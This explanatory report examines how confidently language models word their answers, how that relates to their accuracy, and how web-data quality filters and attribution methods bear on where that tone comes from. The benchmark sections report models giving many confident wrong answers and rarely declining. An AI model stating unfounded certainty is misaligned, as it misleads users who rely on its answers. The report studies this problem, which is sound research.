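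The language of the question has a similar effect. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten example answers, five certain and five uncertain, to encourage the models to use words that express certainty or uncertainty. The researchers ran the test with three sets of examples, which produced 22,482 answers per model in each language.

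When GPT-4o used a phrase that raters considered strong, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 15% of the time. The larger Llama model was wrong 39% of the time when it used strong phrases, and the smaller one 49%. Those error rates are too high for phrases that express near-absolute certainty, but the phrases could still be informative if the models were wrong more often when they used weaker ones. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases than when it used moderate or weak ones. For the Llama models there was no significant difference, so their choice of phrase gave readers essentially no help in judging whether an answer was correct.

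On an ordinary run of the test, GPT-4o answered 77% of the questions correctly in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin. Yet 59% of its markers in Japanese were weak, while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong. Linguists have found the same tendencies in human speakers of the two languages. Such a large change in tone, with almost no change in accuracy, is good evidence that a model's wording depends on convention at least as much as on knowledge.

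The extra hedging in Japanese may not protect readers much. In a second experiment, bilingual participants saw the beginning of a model's answer to a difficult geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They were more likely to ignore expressions of uncertainty in Japanese than in English.

### Answering or declining

Most of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The best figures for the newest models come from factuality benchmarks, which record whether a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. Declining is the clearest way to express doubt, and it is harder for readers to overlook than a hedge.

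*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 100% means the model never declines when it doesn't know.

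When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs it. By late 2026, the top score was 54, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives enough figures to estimate what two recent models did with every 100 questions. The GPT-5.5 row comes from the company's ranking on an earlier version of the test, so it isn't strictly comparable.

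| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1, one version behind the current Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but declined to answer much less often. About 24% of Fable 5.1's definite answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. So a definite answer is now useful evidence of correctness with some models and much weaker evidence with others.

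Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra, a net score of 44 on the earlier version of the test, slightly ahead of Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so its accuracy was at most 65%. Together with the net score, that means its hallucination rate was about 60% or less.

A low hallucination rate isn't always a sign of good judgement, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the current version, 4%, but its net score of at most 46 implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

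Developers' own tests show that a model's willingness to decline affects how many wrong answers it gives. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on a multilingual test and was wrong on 12.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The summary calls this well calibrated, but if the remaining 32.7% were right, the model was still wrong on 27% of the questions it tried to answer.

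OpenAI's published figures are harder to interpret. Fortune compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases flagged by users, but users can flag only the errors they notice, and an authoritative tone makes errors harder to notice.

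Benchmarks like these don't take hedging into account, so some of Fable's 22 wrong answers may have been hedged. The figures are therefore an upper limit on confident errors in these tests.

Confident wording is weakly linked to accuracy in present models. If a recent model hedges or declines to answer, you have some reason to doubt that it knows the answer. A confident answer is less reliable evidence that it does know, because models also make plain statements when they are wrong, and the difference between "likely" and "almost certain" means little across subjects. Still, the best current models tend to sound less sure when they know less, at least when the prompt or the test gives them a reason to express doubt.

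None of this shows where the confident tone comes from. The studies tested finished assistants, after both pretraining and post-training, mostly on exam, trivia and professional questions rather than the household advice that content farms specialized in. GPT-4o's hedging in Japanese and certainty in Mandarin look like imitation of human writing, but it could have learned those habits at either stage of training and from almost any fluent writer.

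## Which confident but inaccurate text gets past quality filters

A model can learn the tone of content farms only if their articles are in its training data. Developers discard most of the web text they collect, including much of the obvious junk. But the filters they have described publicly mostly score a page on its style, format and subject, and few check whether it is true. A tidy explainer with a factual error therefore has a good chance of getting through.

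### Content farms in public training sets

In 2023 the Washington Post ranked the websites in C4, a training set Google built from a 2019 web crawl, by how many tokens each contributed. The ranking covered 15.7 million sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google’s C4 dataset*. Google's patent search, Wikipedia and the document library Scribd came first, and eHow was not among the 25 largest sites. This is weak evidence about content farms as a group, because the ranking doesn't show how much text thousands of small sites contributed together. C4 also predates machine-written content farms.

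A more recent audit, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), used an AI agent to search for systematic faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public training set covering more than a thousand languages. The agent found a machine-written content farm that used 2,851 addresses on free hosting services. The farm accounted for 5.3% of the 26.5 million Slovak pages and, because its pages were long, 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from early 2023 it made up 38.7% of the pages. FineWeb2's developers had already applied rules against duplicates, wrong languages and malformed text, and 86.6% of the farm's pages would have passed even stricter rules.

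A native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages defective, meaning useless or in the wrong language, compared with 2 of 25 ordinary pages. The audit didn't measure how many of the farm's claims were false. A single farm's share of the text is probably lower in English, where there is far more other text, but no comparable count for English seems to exist.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publish in bulk with AI tools, shows how quickly mass-produced pages can enter a crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so these articles are a tiny share, but they could matter on the few subjects the network writes about constantly.

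A page in Common Crawl may never enter a model's training data. DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model reproduced an article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed that site, or the model may have trained on its pages without memorizing them. The test could not cover most of the Pravda articles because they appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023.

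Outsiders can't check the leading models directly because their developers publish so little about their data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports to learn how developers filter harmful text. Most developers had not released the code for their filters, and the reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention such filtering. The survey covers harmful text rather than poor explainers, but a developer that doesn't describe one filter is unlikely to describe the other. The evidence below comes from public training sets, and the largest companies may have better filters than the ones used on those sets.

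### How a quality classifier works

Simple rules can catch pages that are too short, repeat themselves or consist mostly of symbols. They can't tell a good article from a bad one written in complete sentences, so developers add a quality classifier. The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference set of text that seems good, and take a random sample of web pages.
2. Train a small model to tell the two apart.
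3. Use that model to give every page in the collection a score from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the pages with the highest scores, often the top 10%.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page x:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref is how common a type of page is in the reference set, and p_web is how common it is on the web. If brisk how-to articles made up 6% of the reference set and 2% of the web, they would score 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. An article with wrong instructions would get the same score as one with right instructions, unless the mistake showed in the wording.

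OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020. Its reference set combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI also kept some low-scoring pages at random to keep the training data varied. A page with score s had a (2 − s)^−α chance of being kept, where a larger α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a public training set built the same way, used α = 3. At that setting, a page with a score of zero had a one in eight chance, and the filter kept about 24% of its input.

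Two newer classifiers, both from 2024, have had more influence on public training sets. The first belongs to FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had Llama 3 70B, a large Meta model, grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades, because running the large one over the whole web would take too much computation, and kept pages that scored at least 3. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that this produced 1.3 trillion tokens. Under the grading instructions, pages earn points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not for accuracy. The small model also processes only 512 tokens at a time, roughly 400 words, so a long article's score may depend on its opening.

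The second classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets. The classifier's reference set of 200,000 examples is unusual. Half come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions. The rest come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example pairs a question with its highest-voted answer. The question had to draw at least three comments, and the answer had to score at least five. The classifier is very simple and works from single words and pairs of words.

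Forum votes are a poor test of accuracy. Many voters on "Explain Like I'm Five" don't know the subject, so they can judge only whether an explanation is clear and convincing. According to the reward explanation, human raters in post-training have the same weakness. Readers who do know the subject probably vote down some of the worst answers, but the developers did no fact-checking of their own.

The machine-written half may matter more for tone. A classifier trained on it scores web pages partly by how much they resemble a chatbot's answers. Developers who filter with that classifier therefore select for an assistant's manner before post-training begins. A base model could pick up that manner even if its data contained no content-farm text.

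### What the filters let in

Both filters are still in use, at least for smaller open models. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a model whose web text passed through the DataComp-LM filter and then the FineWeb-Edu classifier. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists "Explain Like I'm Five" among the good examples for its own classifier.

Format strongly affects the DataComp-LM score. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier built the same way scored many well-formed, informative texts at 0%. Many of these looked like news articles, and the paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat anything other than questions and answers as low quality. An eHow article answers a question in plain language, so it should score higher than a carefully reported news story. This is an inference from the format, since no published figure gives the share of content-farm pages that pass.

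*Nemotron-CC*, by Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), provides the closest evidence, a list of the sites that supplied the most high-scoring pages from one 2021 crawl. Answers.com, where members of the public answer each other's questions, supplied 8,103 of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, while Wikipedia supplied 6,867. DataComp-LM's classifier chose 10,790 pages from Answers.com, and Wikipedia was not among its top 20 sites. eHow is in neither top 20. Britannica, NASA and the US National Institutes of Health rank high on FineWeb-Edu's list, but its top 1,000 sites also include 111papers.com and adidasshoesoutletwholesale.com. These counts depend on how many pages of each site were in the crawl, so they don't show what share of each site's pages a filter accepted.

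The two classifiers also favor different pages. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one of them rated highly, only 10% were rated highly by both. Su and colleagues used this difference to collect more text. They combined DataComp-LM's classifier with two new ones that grade educational value, and gave each page the highest of its three scores. This raised the share of text that counted as high quality to 25%, from between 9% and 14% with any one of the three. They also stopped applying the older rules to high-scoring pages, because the rules were removing 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. A content-farm article therefore needs a high score from only one of the three classifiers to bypass the older rules.

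### The same page in a better style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much style alone affects a page's score. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu comes from, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that Su and colleagues built.

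| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, graded by Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, graded by Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the standard threshold of 3. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, which it describes as a share of all the pages tested, while the body gives 6%. Either figure is a large effect, because Su and colleagues found that this classifier normally lets through only about 8% of web text. Even at a threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages got past the classifier.

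The researchers also sorted pages into 26 subject areas, with 20,000 pages in each, and rewriting raised the average score in every area. The scores therefore don't depend only on what a page teaches. Some of the increase may be deserved, though. A rewritten page can be clearer than the original and free of menus and advertisements, and it may fit more of its content into the 512 tokens that the classifier reads. The researchers also didn't check how faithfully the model kept the information in 100,000 pages.

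They then tested whether the problem starts with the large model whose grades the classifier copies. Three master's students graded each of 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the 0.77 probably overstates the gap on ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that the large model itself overrates some pages with little educational value.

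A Wikipedia style doesn't guarantee a high score, either. *It's All Training* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 English documents from each of several collections. Wikipedia text averaged 1.64, well below the usual threshold of 3, while SYNTH, a fully machine-written collection, averaged 2.23. Much of Wikipedia is about footballers, villages and albums, which are far from any school curriculum. An explainer about a school subject can therefore outscore a well-sourced biography, even if the explainer is wrong.

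### Removing bad pages

Nait Saada and colleagues offer an explanation for why models trained on filtered text do better on tests even if the filters reward the wrong things. They trained small models on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several reference sets, and tested them on school science questions. Stricter filtering generally raised the scores. But with most reference sets, the strictest filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference text, which should not happen if a filter works by finding pages that resemble that text.

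Under the filter's scoring formula, a page can score highly either because similar pages are common in the reference set or because they are rare on the web. The highest-scoring pages tend to be those least like ordinary web text, which is full of noise. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a filter to build a new reference set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. They then used that set as the reference for a second round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% from that round got 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages at scale.

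Filters of this kind remove a great deal of junk, including spam and broken pages from the worst content farms. But an unreliable page can still pass if it looks different enough from that junk.

By the same formula, how-to articles should score lower as content farms multiply. In the earlier example, they made up 2% of the web and scored 0.75. If machine-written farms raised that share to 12%, the articles would score 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33, and a strict filter would drop most of them, including the good ones. This would happen only if developers retrained the classifier on a current sample of the web, because the 2024 version would still give the 2024 scores.

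A classifier can also be shown fluent but useless text more directly. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) did this with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which they describe as fluent text of low utility, such as repetitive instructions. Models trained on the resulting selection did better on tests in French and Spanish. Of the filters discussed here, this one targets text most like that of content farms, but it judges usefulness rather than accuracy, so a short, confident and wrong article could still pass. Turki and colleagues also could not tell whether their classifiers had learned to recognize meaning or only formatting patterns.

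### Do higher scores mean fewer errors?

Only one study seems to have compared a filter's scores with factual reliability. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier from its published description. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated unreliable. The two sets of scores were distributed almost identically (p = 0.085). With samples of that size, this result means that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles above any threshold would differ by only about two percentage points.

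The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many true stories, so the test could miss a modest link between filter score and accuracy. The test also used news rather than explainers, and the filter it examined is now six years old. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of the FineWeb-Edu or DataComp-LM classifiers.

Gururangan and colleagues found that style affected quality scores. They studied 10,000 opinion pieces from US high school newspapers. After controlling for topic, pieces with a first- or second-person pronoun scored 5 percentage points lower, and pieces twice as long scored 9 points higher. Because "I think" and "I'm not sure" contain a first-person pronoun, a filter with this tendency may remove some honest expressions of doubt and keep impersonal prose that sounds authoritative.

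Tests on deliberately sabotaged text suggest that filters remove nonsense much more easily than plausible material with mistakes. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that a reconstruction of FineWeb's filtering kept only 3.0% of these pages. Poison Fountain, another anti-AI project, serves crawlers faulty code. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of the code they audited, yet 93.6% of it survived the filters of StarCoder2, a public project for training models on code. The two results come from different filters and different kinds of text, so the comparison is indirect.

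Some newer filters do assess accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025), on a set of French and English models, includes factual reliability and the use of credible sources among its grading criteria, but combines all the criteria into a single quality score. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) grades factual accuracy separately but instructs the grading model to ignore facts outside its knowledge and concentrate on obvious errors. Such a grader might well catch the advice to keep bread in the refrigerator, because plenty of sources explain why that is wrong, but it would miss a false date of birth for an obscure chemist.

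Researchers could begin the missing comparison with existing labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 24 trillion tokens that labels the quality of each page's content, including its technical correctness. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) defines technical correctness as both factual and syntactic. A page can therefore get a lower rating for bad grammar as well as for factual errors, and researchers would have to separate the two before comparing the labels with classifier scores.

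Developers can also check where a page comes from. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, studied ten classifiers and found that about half of the variation in their scores was between sites rather than between pages on the same site. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about a farm from a few of its pages. Someone has to find each farm first, but blocking a known one takes little computation. Šuppa and colleagues' finished tests, which rely on information such as web addresses, scanned all 26.5 million Slovak pages in 0.7 seconds, whereas having a language model read them would have cost at least $12,000.

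Links from other sites might help filters catch confident but inaccurate text. Visokay and colleagues found that the two least-linked groups of sites accounted for 79% of the recent growth in pages with AI-generated text. Ostendorff found that links were a poor guide to classifier scores. Choosing sites by how central they were in the web's network of links gave between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random, depending on the classifier. Links therefore seem to provide information that the classifiers lack, although neither study shows that well-linked pages are more accurate.

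### Rewriting weak pages

Strict filters leave too little text for the longest training runs, so some developers now rewrite the pages they would otherwise discard. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used a fairly small model, Mistral NeMo 12B, to turn 403 billion tokens of low-scoring web text into 336 billion tokens of new text, about 5% of the finished training set. They instructed the model to paraphrase the text in high-quality English, "as in sentences on Wikipedia".

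Suppose a forum post reads "not sure but i keep my bread in the fridge, seems to last longer". A Wikipedia-style version might be "Refrigeration keeps bread fresh for longer." The new version is no more accurate, but it omits the writer's doubt and any sign that the claim comes from one person's experience. A good paraphrase could preserve the doubt, but the instructions don't ask for that, and encyclopedias rarely use phrases like "not sure but".

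Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the rewritten text for factual accuracy or faithfulness to the original. When they compared models trained with and without it, rewriting raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that misinformation introduced by the rewriting may explain the drops on some tests. A one-point difference between two training runs could easily be chance, and none of the tests measured tone. Rewriting could plausibly make text sound more authoritative without making it more accurate, but nobody has counted the hedges or errors before and after.

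The rewritten weak pages may also have had little influence on Nvidia's own model. For its longest training run, Nvidia used only text it rated medium quality or better. That text included material that Mistral NeMo had generated from high-scoring pages, most of it questions and answers, which make up about 500 billion tokens. In one example, the question is whether flossing matters if you brush your teeth twice a day, and the answer begins "Yes, flossing is important". Training on this text exposes a model to an enormous number of short questions with plain, unhedged answers before any post-training. The source pages passed the filters most easily and include Britannica and government health sites as well as weaker explainers. If this material teaches a model to sound sure, the question-and-answer format is a more likely cause than content farms.

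Paraphrasing content-farm articles in the style of Wikipedia could make their influence on models harder to undo. Models may be able to learn to associate keyword-heavy titles and padding with unreliable text, but the paraphrase removes those signs and keeps any false claims.

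## Tracing a confident tone back to training text

Some content-farm text gets past the filters and into the training data, but that doesn't show that a model took its tone from it. Researchers have looked for such a link by comparing how often words of certainty appear in different kinds of text and in models' writing, and by estimating which training documents made a particular output more likely. Nobody seems to have applied either method to content farms, so the evidence comes from forums, news, novels and the example answers that developers use in post-training.

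### Counting words of certainty

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues counted how often twelve phrases appeared in the part of The Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of sites where people answer each other's questions. They reported 280 expressions of certainty per million words in questions and 104 in answers. For hedges, the figures were 222 in questions and 436 in answers. People asking questions on these sites seem to sound more certain than those answering them.

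The finding about certainty depends almost entirely on the phrase "I know". The paper's main text mentions "I'm sure" and "It must be", but the totals cover seven phrases, and "I know" makes up most of the total count.

| Phrase | Per million words, questions | Per million words, answers |
|---|---|---|
| I know | 245 | 69 |
| I'm sure, I am sure | 25 | 20 |
| It must be | 8 | 14 |
| I'm certain, I am certain, evidently it's | 2 | 1 |
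| All seven | 280 | 104 |

Without "I know", the totals are about 34 in questions and 35 in answers. People who ask for help may write "I know" to explain what they have already tried, as in "I know I can restart it, but that doesn't help", rather than to claim they have the answer. The finding about hedges is more robust because, although "I think" makes up most of the total, the other four hedges are also about twice as common in answers as in questions.

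Counts of these words can also mislead because people don't always use them literally. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of the matches and found "I'm sure" in remarks such as "I'm sure it's a simple error", which is closer to admitting ignorance. Of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

Together, the twelve phrases appear only 540 times per million words in answers, or in about one sentence in 90 if sentences average 20 words. English has many other markers, so the share of marked sentences is higher, but plain statements probably still dominate. A model could learn to state most claims without a marker from Stack Exchange alone, even though it isn't a content farm and people there hedge fairly often.

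The same researchers tested whether expressions of certainty or doubt affect a model's answers by adding one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's", to the end of a trivia question and letting GPT-3 continue. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases expressing doubt and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The gap between hedges and words such as "undoubtedly" was about 8 percentage points for GPT-3 and 3 for GPT-4, so it may be smaller still in current models.

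Zhou and colleagues think mimicry may explain this. If hedges tend to accompany answers online, a hedge in the prompt could make a good answer more likely. The result is some evidence that models associate a style of writing with the kinds of text it appeared in during training. But the researchers chose the wording here and the model supplied only the fact, whereas a model making a confident error generates both.

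A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to that situation. The researchers showed GPT-3 about 50 example answers, adding a strengthener only when the model had given the right answer a probability above 50%. On 100 new questions, GPT-3 was right 80% of the time when it added a strengthener and 79% when it didn't. When the examples instead added hedges to low-probability answers, it was right 74% of the time with a hedge and 83% without. So GPT-3 learned something about when to hedge, but it copied the strengtheners without learning when they were justified.

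### Comparing chatbots with other writing

Ulmer and colleagues compared chatbots with four kinds of writing: 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. They ranked markers by how often each appeared, then did the same for several commercial chatbots' answers to exam questions. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of markers:

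τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the pairs were in the same order for the chatbots and the texts.

This is weak evidence that chatbots got their tone from these texts. Ulmer and colleagues say they don't know whether the texts were in the chatbots' training data. Even if they were, "may" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any English writing, so a chatbot that had learned English from any source would produce a positive τ. The τ was positive for all four kinds of writing, including the books.

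The list of markers also causes problems, because it counts "will" and "fact" as strengtheners, along with "likely" and "I believe", which many readers would call hedges. "The loaf will keep for a week" therefore contains a strengthener, but "The loaf keeps for a week" doesn't. To implicate content farms, researchers would have to show that chatbots write more like them than like encyclopedias, and the comparison would have to include plain statements that contain no markers.

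Ulmer and colleagues also examined 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets, collections of questions and answers that developers use in post-training. All but Tülu 3 contained more strengtheners than weakeners. One of these, OpenHermes 2.5, was part of the reference set for DataComp-LM's quality classifier, so the classifier could favor web pages that contain the same strengtheners. But most markers were ambiguous in every dataset except Aya, and "should", "must" and "have to" count as strengtheners even in ordinary advice.

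### How data attribution works

Correlations can't separate the effect of one source from the effect of everything else a model has read. Data attribution tries to do so by estimating how an output would change if a given document had not been in the training data. The most direct method is to remove the document, train the model again and compare:

effect of document z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

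f can be any measurement, such as the probability of a particular sentence. Because training involves some randomness, researchers would have to repeat the training several times for each document. That is impossible with billions of documents and a large model, so they use approximations.

Most approximations use gradients. When a model trains on a document z, each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) moves slightly in the direction that makes z more probable:

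new parameters = old parameters − η∇L(z)

L(z) is the loss, the model's average penalty for predicting the words of z. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how quickly that loss rises as each parameter increases. A small training step on z changes the loss on some output y by about −η∇L(y)·∇L(z), where η is the step size. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If that sum is positive, training on z made y more likely.

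Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for its output is (4, 3). A document with gradient (3, 4) gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so training on it made the output more likely. A document with gradient (−4, 3) gives −16 + 9 = −7, so it made the output less likely. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up these products over several versions of the model saved during training. Some researchers divide each product by the lengths of the two gradients so that documents with very large gradients don't dominate. The result, called cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.96 for the first document and −0.28 for the second.

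Influence functions are more ambitious. They estimate what would happen if a document had counted slightly more throughout training and the model had settled into a new best fit:

influence of z on y = −∇L(y)·H⁻¹∇L(z)

H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how much moving the parameters in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A negative result means giving z more weight would lower the loss on y. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H would have about 170 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full, and practical versions of the method use further approximations.

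Text-matching tools such as OLMoTrace search the training data for passages that share wording with an output, without using gradients. They are fast enough to search a whole training set and can find a likely source for a copied phrase, but shared wording doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase there. They are also poorly suited to tracing tone. The sentence "Cold air slows staling" shares words with other pages about bread, whether or not those pages hedge. It shares almost none with a page that states flatly how to jump-start a car, even though the model may have learned its confident tone from that page.

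### Where the estimates go wrong

The approximations can fail badly when researchers act on them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers used influence functions to find the sources of a small model's toxic language. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

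The document scores had mixed toxic passages with stray unusual words in harmless text and common words such as "the". The researchers did much better when they scored individual tokens and subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text. By suppressing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, they cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Hedging probably poses the same difficulty. The word "probably" may be one token in a thousand-token article, and a plain statement has no such token, so a score for the whole article will mostly reflect the article's subject.

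Matlin and colleagues also warn that the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of removing them as a group. A thousand content-farm articles could each have a negligible score but a considerable effect together, because a model trained without one of them can still learn the same thing from the other 999.

Different methods also disagree about which documents matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. In one test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family, such as two gradient methods. Between gradient methods and word matching, it was at most 65%.

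The disagreement between word matching and gradient methods matters because researchers often use word matching to pick out a few candidate documents and then score those with gradients. Schoenegger and Roth recommend using methods from the same family for both steps. They also warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they already want to make. Their study covers fine-tuning data and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the disagreement might be smaller or larger for pretraining.

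### The source of a stated probability

Xia and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have traced a model's expressions of confidence to individual training documents. Their method, TracVC, has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, then ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is correct.
2. Find the ten training documents that share the most words with the question and answer, and another ten that share the most words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. Call these content documents and confidence documents.
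3. Compute the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and the gradient for the whole exchange. To save computation, do this only for the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers at the model's input.
4. Compare every content document with every confidence document, which makes 100 pairs per question. Over all questions, divide the number of pairs in which the content document has the higher score by the number in which the confidence document does.

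In a toy case with three documents of each kind, the content documents score 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, and the confidence documents score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02. The two highest-scoring confidence documents each outscore all three content documents, for six wins. The content documents outscore only the lowest-scoring confidence document, for three wins. The ratio of content wins to confidence wins is 3/6 = 0.5, so the confidence documents appear more influential.

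Xia and colleagues ran this on 4,817 questions with three models from OLMo, a family whose developers publish the training data. The table gives the ratios and, in brackets, the share of pairs that the content documents won.

| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) |

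The largest model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on documents that discuss confidence than on documents about the question. This result is the basis for the researchers' suspicion that models learn only how to sound confident. The ratio is reversed for the two smaller models, and all the shares are fairly close to an even split except those for OLMo2-7B's post-training data.

The researchers suspect that larger models are more sensitive to superficial patterns, but only one of the three models is large. The paper lists the same pretraining data for both OLMo 2 models. If that listing is correct, the data alone can't explain why one model's ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1.

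Other ways of summarizing the scores lead to different conclusions. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential document was a confidence document from the pretraining data in more than half of the cases, but the ten content documents had the higher average score. The toy case shows how this can happen. A confidence document also has the top score there, and the ratio favors the confidence documents, but the content documents have the higher average (0.22 against 0.19) because one confidence document scores so low. Xia and colleagues prefer the ratio because a few extreme scores can't dominate it. That is reasonable, but the finding is fragile because it depends on the choice of summary.

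The ratio may also have little to do with confidence. When the researchers left the model's stated number out of the calculation, the ratio for OLMo2-13B's pretraining data fell only from 0.75 to 0.74. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio reflects the question, the answer and the wording of the request much more than the number itself, so it can't explain why the model wrote 0.9 rather than 0.5.

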